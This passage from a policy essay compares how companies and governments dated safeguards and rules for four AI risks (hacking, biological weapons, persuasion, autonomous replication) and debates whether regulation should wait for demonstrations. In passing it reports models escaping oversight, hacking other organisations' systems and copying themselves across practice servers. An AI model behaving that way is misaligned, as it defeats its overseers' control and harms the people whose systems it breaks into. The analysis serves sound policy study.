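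| Biological weapons | None of the harmful act; the closest proxy is the laboratory trial with novices (2025) | Threshold: Anthropic, September 2023. Stronger safeguards: Anthropic, May 2025 | Binding: the same US order. Condition on research funding: DNA-screening framework, April 2024 |
| Persuasion | Conversations with paid volunteers (2025 and 2026) | Threshold: OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025; Google DeepMind, from September 2025 | Binding: US rule on AI voices in robocalls, February 2024; EU ban on certain manipulative systems, February 2025 |
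| Autonomous replication | A chain of copies across practice servers (May 2026) | Threshold: Anthropic, September 2023, reduced to a "checkpoint" in 2024 | Binding: the same US order |

The first company thresholds all date from the last four months of 2023, so their timing is weak evidence of priorities. Companies wrote them more than a year before the demonstrations in the same rows, because they expected the capabilities. The dates of the safeguards are better evidence, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers.

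### Biological safeguards came before cyber safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had reserved for models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They included filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. In a written planning exercise, people using Opus 4 had scored 63%, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. Anthropic didn't claim this proved that Opus 4 had the capability, but its policy required the safeguards unless it could show that a model lacked that capability, and it could no longer show this for Opus 4.

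Under a policy like this, a risk that is hard to demonstrate can get safeguards sooner than one that is easy to demonstrate, because once a model passes all the available tests, the weakness of those tests becomes a reason to add safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The company didn't treat a model as High for cybersecurity until GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and that decision was also precautionary. Anthropic first held a model back mainly because of its hacking skill in April 2026, with Mythos Preview. Both companies therefore acted on biological risk before cyber risk, OpenAI by about seven months and Anthropic by about eleven.

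Cost may explain part of the gap. Few customers need detailed advice about dangerous pathogens, so a company can block it without losing much business. Filtering cyber requests is harder because network defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

### OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

OpenAI has made measurability an official criterion for deciding which AI capabilities to track. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability when its risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Three categories met these criteria in April 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI demoted autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological risks to a research category. It was still working out how these harms might happen and how to test for them.

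Measurability probably counted against some of the risks OpenAI left off its main list. Nuclear weapons are about as severe as a risk can be, so OpenAI must have had another reason to leave them off, though it may have thought that a model adds little new risk. OpenAI can't have taken "measurable" to mean that someone can demonstrate the harm, since biological risks made the list and would have failed that test. It was evidently willing to rely on proxy tasks.

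OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, although in August 2024 it had rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else it tracked. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, its limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The announcement doesn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It was probably the last, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, because a change of opinion is usually neither instantaneous nor permanent, and other people can argue back. Measurability is an unlikely reason, because persuasion is the easiest of the four risks to measure on people.

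Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how AI manipulates people.

DeepMind and OpenAI had access to much the same published evidence. They differed partly in what they were measuring, since DeepMind's threshold is about manipulation with severe results and OpenAI had been tracking persuasion in general. They also seem to have disagreed about whether the slow effects of AI talking to people belong in a framework for catastrophes, a question that better experiments could not settle.

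OpenAI's decision had less effect in Europe because, a few months later, the company signed an EU code that requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks leave it out.

### Laws that name several risks together

The earliest major government rule, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), came out long before any of the demonstrations in the table. Signed by President Biden, it defined a class of powerful models by the dangers they might pose, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, and evading human control through deception.

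The order then required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests, including any on biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The lower threshold covered the risk with the weakest demonstration, since no public test had shown that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

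President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, marks it as defunct. While the order was in force, it imposed only a binding duty to report and didn't forbid anyone to release a model.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months before the announcement of Mythos Preview. It applies to "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain other crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. It doesn't list mass persuasion or self-copying,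 though a model that copied itself to escape its developer's control would probably qualify.

The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, but the law sets no capability level above which they must withhold a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to generate evidence for later policies, in which companies design their own precautions and public bodies can check their claims. On this reading, legislators acted without waiting for that evidence. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

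The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers all the main risks together: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, but since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and signing is one way to show that they are doing so. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce that requirement in August 2026, and it can in principle restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

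These three texts don't support the idea that companies and governments acted on demonstrable risks first. They list hacking alongside dangers that nobody had demonstrated, and the evidence on hacking was itself thin at the time.

### Two older rules on single risks

Concern about DNA orders started well before modern AI. In 2002 scientists reported making a virus from synthetic DNA, and in 2010 the US government published voluntary guidance for companies that sell such DNA. The 2023 order led to a stricter framework in April 2024, which would require researchers with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screen their orders. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

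This history partly supports the claim about demonstrations, because there had been one in 2002, though by people rather than by a model. But AI's contribution to the risk was still speculative in 2023, and Microsoft's work on designs that evade screening came out two years later. The rule was also easy to introduce, because DNA sellers are a small industry that already kept customer records, and a condition on research grants needs no new law.

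The EU's ban on manipulative AI fits the claim even less well. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission proposed an early version in April 2021, before ChatGPT and years before the large experiments on persuasive chatbots. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

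So the first of the four risks to prompt an outright ban on a kind of AI system was one of the hardest to demonstrate on a whole society. The ban is narrower than it sounds because it requires significant harm. Legislators passed it without a demonstration, but a regulator would probably need something close to one to enforce it.

### The American response to Mythos Preview

The best support for the claim is a US executive order from 2026. The Trump administration had cancelled its predecessor's AI order and generally opposed new AI rules, but on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed an order of his own.

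Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for testing how well models can hack, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The second was a voluntary scheme for developers, which works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
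2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order doesn't authorise mandatory licences for new models or create equivalent tests for biology, persuasion or replication. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days of access, according to *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The cut to 30 days was a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation.

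There is some direct evidence that Mythos Preview added to officials' concern. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials had grown more worried since Anthropic warned about the model's ability to find software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought there was some truth to the alarm. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the danger as models that find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help, which closely matches what Anthropic had reported.

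It is less clear that the public demonstration prompted the response, because outsiders could check very little of it in April. Sacks describes a chief executive giving a warning in person, and officials may also have seen evidence that Anthropic kept from the public. Anthropic might have got a similar response from a credible private briefing, even if no flaws had been repaired.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the voluntary framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August and that talks on the next steps were under way. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations. The breaches may have made officials take the work more seriously, but they can't have prompted it, because the order requiring the framework within 60 days came seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

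### Eighteen days of binding limits

The harshest American measure came on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the new order, but relied on neither that order nor a published test. His administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Fable 5, which the company had released widely that week. Anthropic took both offline. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

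Anthropic complained that the directive didn't specify the security concern. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models. O'Brien quotes him as saying that almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the action had a factual basis.

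On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, while the supposedly safer Fable 5 stayed offline. It lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Evidence about the models' hacking ability seems unlikely to explain this sequence, because the stronger model came back into use first.

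At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers, even though it said the model hadn't crossed the company's own risk threshold. In July, two people familiar with the matter said the government had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases. Representative Lori Trahan objected that officials were deciding company by company, without any law, process or oversight.

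Cyber was therefore the first of the four risks over which the US government stopped an AI company from offering a model. A well-known demonstration had come two months earlier, but nobody published one to justify this decision.

### Where each risk stood in early December 2026

| Risk | Laws and codes that name it | Government tests | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | EU Code, SB 53 | British and US institutes; a voluntary US scheme for this risk alone | US export controls on two models, 12 to 30 June 2026 |
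| Biological weapons | EU Code, SB 53 | British and US institutes, partly in secret | No separate limit on models |
| Persuasion | AI Act, EU Code | British research on volunteers | EU ban, narrow but still in force |
| Autonomous replication | EU Code and SB 53, as part of losing control | British tests such as RepliBench | No separate limit |

The AI Act's general duty to reduce systemic risk also covers all four risks. The table leaves out laws that already punished the harm itself, including the criminal laws against hacking and biological weapons.

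A government can also decide what counts as demonstrated. When the US Commerce Department renamed its AI institute CAISI in June 2025, it told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The department included biosecurity even though nobody could test the harmful act. "Demonstrable" seems to have meant something like "concrete enough for specialists to assess", which is a much weaker standard than requiring a repaired flaw as proof.

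### From hacking incidents to general bills

After the summer, American proposals went beyond cyber. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory safety standards and independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. They wanted the rules to cover advanced AI in general, although much of their evidence was about models that had escaped oversight and hacked other people's systems.

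On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to strong internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee at each company to review the results. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law. The one specific risk it addresses is again hacking. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a commitment to stop models from breaking into technical systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it.

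Duball attributes the pressure for the accord partly to the cybersecurity incidents and partly to developers' own calls to slow down. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines are more specific than anything in the accord Trump announced, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

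Congress had three serious bills by 4 December, and had passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
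- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

SAFE would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost at once.

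These bills all cover more than hacking. The evidence about hacking seems to have made many legislators more willing to regulate advanced AI as a whole, including dangers for which the evidence was no better than before. If they had dealt only with what someone had demonstrated, they would presumably have written a law about hacking alone.

The summer's incidents can't explain all of this either. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach. Its national framework for audits, incident reports and risk assessments must have taken longer than that to draft, and a month earlier O'Brien had described Trahan as a co-author of a bipartisan bill to regulate AI. The incidents more plausibly explain why the bills' approach to state law changed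 afterwards. The July bill aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules, whereas none of the December bills would override stronger state laws.

### Other explanations for the order

Expected severity explains the companies' decisions better than ease of demonstration does. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and a company that waited for proof might not get it until a disaster happened. Severity also helps explain why OpenAI kept biology on its list and dropped persuasion. It doesn't explain why the US government built its first dedicated tests of 2026 around hacking, unless officials had come to think a cyberattack was likely and imminent.

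Those tests make more sense given who was available to run them. The June order assigned work to the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury, all of which already dealt with attacks on computer networks. It also directed prosecutors to prioritise existing laws against hacking. Autonomous replication has no obvious agency to handle it, no existing statute that covers it and no dedicated rule. This explanation predicts the form of a rule well but its timing less well, because the NSA and CISA existed long before June 2026.

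Regulators can respond quickly to an incident when an existing law applies. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the US communications regulator ruled that a 1991 law restricting robocalls covered AI-generated voices. Nobody had shown that the calls changed the result, but the regulator didn't need that evidence. It was ruling on a type of phone call, so it could avoid the hardest question, which was how persuasive the model was.

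National security interest probably explains much of the attention to cyber. A model that finds security flaws is useful to a government's own hackers and to the people who defend its networks, so officials would want early access even if the model posed no danger to the public. The June order is largely about strengthening American systems, and it lets the government help choose who else gets the newest models early. A biological test is less useful to a government that has agreed not to have biological weapons, though it still matters for defence.

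Free-speech law best explains why Europe and the United States treat AI persuasion differently. The scientific evidence is the same in both places, but the EU has a ban and SB 53 omits the subject. American courts strongly protect political speech, even when it is false. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI election content on these grounds. The EU also regulates technology more readily in general, which may explain part of the difference.

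### What the dates can support

Companies and governments did not simply act first on the risks that had been demonstrated. Governments named biological weapons, hacking and loss of control together in 2023, before anyone had demonstrated much about any of them. Companies strengthened their biological safeguards first because they couldn't rule the danger out. Europe banned some manipulative systems before the main experiments on persuasive AI had finished.

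The dates support a narrower claim, that a demonstration seems to help most when the people to be persuaded would rather not regulate. An administration that had cancelled one set of rules and opposed others changed its mind about a single risk within two months of a dramatic and partly checkable demonstration. It didn't change its mind about biology at the same time, although Anthropic had put precautionary biological safeguards in place a year earlier. People who were already worried, such as Anthropic's safety staff and those who wrote the 2023 order, acted without a demonstration.

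This is only one government changing course once. In the same months, models were getting better at everything, the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, and factions inside the White House were bargaining. The order of the rules also doesn't match the order of the demonstrations. With only four risks, even an exact match wouldn't show much, because four things can be ordered in 24 ways and a match would have about a 4% chance of happening by luck.

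A better comparison would hold the risk and the government constant and change only the public evidence. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI recently announced come close to such a case. The companies had briefed the government privately, but outsiders had seen no demonstration. According to Hashim and colleagues, the NSA responded by urging "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. On cyber risks, at least, officials seem able to act quickly on evidence that the public can't check.

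## Should rules wait for a demonstration?

The NSA could urge people to upgrade their cryptography without showing the evidence, because hardly anyone opposes better cryptography. Someone who wants to restrict an AI model has opponents, who usually ask for proof of harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, and others have resolved the dilemma in opposite ways.

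### The case for waiting

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from AI, and said that the state's approach had to rest on evidence and science. Several Californian members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, along with others of similar views, and argue against them. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood AI's "marginal risks", the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected to any estimate of the chance of an AI disaster, because there is no past data to check it against.

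Some people in this camp want a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, as Rishi Bommasani and 16 others argued in a 2024 article. That would still let a government require companies to report what they find.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports regulation but has made a good argument against regulating too early. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 Anthropic already expected models to become dangerous in biology but couldn't tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risk, so Anthropic supported laws that required only transparency.

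The companies' lists of dangerous capabilities can change quickly. Since late 2023, OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its framework, and Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from its thresholds. A law that copied their lists from that time would now require companies to track both. The companies may have been wrong to drop them, but a company can correct its policy much faster than a legislature can correct a law.

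Early rules can also slow useful research. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will block some questions from people working on vaccines. But these losses are about as hard to demonstrate as the harms. Nobody can identify a medicine that a filter prevented, so opponents of early rules rely on inference too.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Researchers can study some effects much more easily than others, so a government that waits for proof will neglect whatever is hard to study. Of the four risks compared here, it would write strict rules on hacking and almost no rules on biological weapons, although a biological attack could kill far more people.

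A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Nine successes are not strong evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch.

Their other comparison is with tobacco, and they quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they chose a case in which the danger turned out to be real. When a doctor told Congress in 1965 to wait for better evidence, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Nobody has comparable data on AI and biological weapons. The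 tobacco history shows that companies can demand evidence in bad faith, which is a reason to look at who is asking, but some of the people asking now have no commercial interest in the answer.

The more useful part of the paper is its distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a model, such as by forbidding its release. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by making them register a model or report on their tests. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because the reports would reduce that ignorance. They list 15 process rules, and in February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted one and the European Union nine.

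The two camps now nearly agree on process rules. In July 2025, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, 2025). California's SB 53 applies this principle, as Ziosi describes. The two camps still disagree, mostly about whether governments should limit models before the evidence arrives.

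Process rules also depend on somebody being able to get the missing evidence. A reporting duty could make a company publish how many false alarms its model raises, or how often its chatbot brings up politics. But it could not reveal whether a self-copying model would survive attempts to remove it, because no safe test of that exists. For a risk like that, a government that passes process rules and then waits for evidence may wait indefinitely.

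### Who produces the demonstrations

Developers choose most of what the public sees, and they can choose to disclose nothing. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, according to Casper and colleagues. They also quote standard legal advice that warns companies against putting known dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might find the document.

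A striking demonstration, however, brings publicity and access to officials. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei published his latest call for legislation on 30 November. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The timing illustrates how much control a developer has over which dangers lawmakers hear about and when, but it doesn't make the finding less true.

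*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply, even if all of it is accurate. Experts also move between the two sides. One of Ziosi's co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, as their report discloses.

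Regulatory capture ordinarily means that an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major American airline in 40 years. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, makes this charge against Amodei's plan. He argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a large company can afford but the makers of many small custom models can't. In September he had gone further and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off much of the public alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

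In October, Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the threshold of 10^25 computing operations, which he thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when anyone can download and alter them. In the persuasion experiments, a small downloadable model matched an earlier version of GPT-4o, which supports their argument.

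People who want more regulation distrust the companies as well. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Sacks expects rules so heavy that they shut out small rivals, while other critics expect rules so light that the leading companies carry on as before with official approval. The proposals offer some evidence of the companies' motives. Amodei doesn't want the rules to stop states from passing stronger laws, or compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for both. OpenAI's proposed framework looks more self-interested. The Institute for Security and Technology's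 *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods or thresholds.

The best reply to the capture charge is that outsiders can confirm a result whatever the motives of those who announced it. OpenBSD's flaw was in the code whether or not Anthropic wanted publicity, and HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme because the attack worked. People can also use suspicion of motives to support whichever side they prefer. Casper and colleagues complained that five of the 2024 article's authors had undisclosed company ties and saw a call for more evidence as convenient for industry, while Sacks now thinks the same of alarming evidence.

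But confirmation shows only whether the model has the capability. Someone can accept that every patched flaw was real and still think Anthropic's bill is a bad response. Confirmation is also much harder to get in biology, so the accusation of regulatory capture is most damaging there.

### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Amodei thinks transparency alone is no longer enough. In June he wrote that Mythos Preview had made the risks "undeniable", and he proposed mandatory outside tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, but not for persuasion.

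Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extends this to five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main terms:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
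- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
- The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

The waiting period is unusual because it would apply to any model with significantly greater capabilities, without anyone having to prove that a particular model is dangerous. It is about as long as the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, so a team that had prepared in advance could run a similar trial while the company waited. But the wait restricts only the company's own research, so customers could have the model before the trial finished unless the government also blocked the release.

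Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports most of this but thinks it far too weak. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which he thinks would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up. These figures come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants a pause, and compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

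### Five remedies and four risks

Several of Amodei's principles are versions of remedies that others have proposed. The table compares the main ones:

| Remedy | Cyber | Biological weapons | Persuasion | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must argue that a model is safe | Must rely on safeguards, since the best models can attack networks | Must rely on safeguards once a model passes every test | Can't exclude small effects on an election | Works while models still fail easy tests |
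| Evaluators inside companies | Could check withheld flaws and false alarms | Could read withheld results, though from proxy tasks | Could see how often chatbots raise politics | Could inspect the real security around a model's weights |
| Regular pooled trials | Worthwhile with human defenders | The largest gain | Worthwhile if they last months | Only on closed networks |
| Preset triggers | Clear: the model controls the network or doesn't | Many false alarms | No agreed level of harm | Clear for copying, not for survival |
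| Rules at choke points | No single point; faster repair helps | Sellers of synthetic DNA | Phone calls and texts, but not chatbots | Cloud companies, but not household devices |

Requiring developers to argue that a model is safe reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy did this for Claude Opus 4, and it worked tolerably well because narrow biology filters had little downside for the company. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling argument that a very capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, such as cyber tests. Mandatory outside testing would reduce that temptation, but it would not resolve Westover's main objection, which is strongest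 for persuasion because small effects are hard to rule out there.

Evaluators inside companies are a better answer to selective reporting, because they can see results that a developer would rather not publish. They could help most in assessing persuasion, since companies hold the records of what chatbots tell people in ordinary use. But everyone else still has to trust the evaluators.

Pooled trials would let several companies share the cost and compare their models with the same internet-only group. The 2025 laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial of 1,150 people, roughly enough to reliably detect a doubling of the odds, would cost about $14 million. If six large developers split the cost of two trials a year, as often as Righetti recommends, each would pay under $5 million a year.

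A preset trigger commits a company or regulator to a response before anyone knows the result. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thinks this amounts to no limits. This criticism seems too harsh if someone outside the company sets the thresholds, but fair if the company can set them itself.

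Triggers are also only as reliable as the tests they are based on. In the invented biology quiz from the beginning, 90% of dangerous models pass, but so do 60% of harmless ones. If 20 out of 100 models were dangerous, 66 would set off the trigger, and 48 of those would be harmless. That many false alarms would be acceptable if the response were a cheap filter, but a ban on release would be very expensive because it would block all 48 harmless models.

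Writing the trigger early also helps policymakers avoid improvising. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers who haven't designed a way to slow AI down will adopt a flawed one later, perhaps after an incident. The 18-day restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which came without a stated reason, shows what improvisation can look like.

Rules at choke points avoid the argument about models. A DNA seller can screen an order without knowing whether AI helped to design it, and the screening also protects against people who never used AI. The American rule on AI voices in robocalls worked in a similar way. Such rules are weaker when the choke point has gaps, and Microsoft found one in DNA screening. To guard against replication, cloud companies could check who rents powerful processors, but this wouldn't stop a model that breaks into somebody else's server.

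### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute depends on how likely a warning is. Suppose that a danger is real with probability p and would cause harm H. If it is real, a convincing warning arrives in time with probability w. A rule costs C whenever a government adopts it, and prevents the harm completely. Acting now costs C. Waiting costs C if the danger is real and a warning comes, H if the danger is real and none comes, and nothing if there was no danger. Acting now is therefore cheaper on average when:

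C < p(1 − w)H ÷ (1 − pw)

With an invented p of 20%, the results are:

| Chance of a timely warning | Highest cost worth paying now |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% of the harm |
| 50% | 11% of the harm |
| 10% | 18% of the harm |

Two people who agree about the danger and the harm can therefore assign a rule values that differ more than sevenfold, only because they expect different warnings. They may also disagree about C, the rule's cost. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of unnecessary paperwork negligible, while Sacks thinks similar duties could ruin small companies.

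The case for waiting is strongest where evidence is easiest to get, and weakest for biology. Hacking has already produced warnings, including last summer's break-ins, which did limited damage. A weak self-copying program that people managed to remove would be a warning about replication. In biology, the first clear sign might be an outbreak. Persuasion might never produce a clear sign, since a small effect on an election could go unnoticed.

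People also disagree about whether a warning about one risk is evidence of others. Amodei treats Mythos Preview as a sign that biological risks may soon follow. Mythos Preview is some evidence that models can improve suddenly, but it doesn't show whether a novice could use one in a laboratory. Westover thinks the summer's incidents and the companies' poor security already justify slowing AI research, without waiting for better tests.

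A confidential warning helps only if the people who have to act believe it. People who trust government testers will expect to hear about a biological danger in time, but others will expect silence or exaggeration. Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A regulator that blocked a model because of the information it could provide about pathogens would have to keep some of the reasons secret, so the company's rivals, customers and critics could not check whether the decision was arbitrary.
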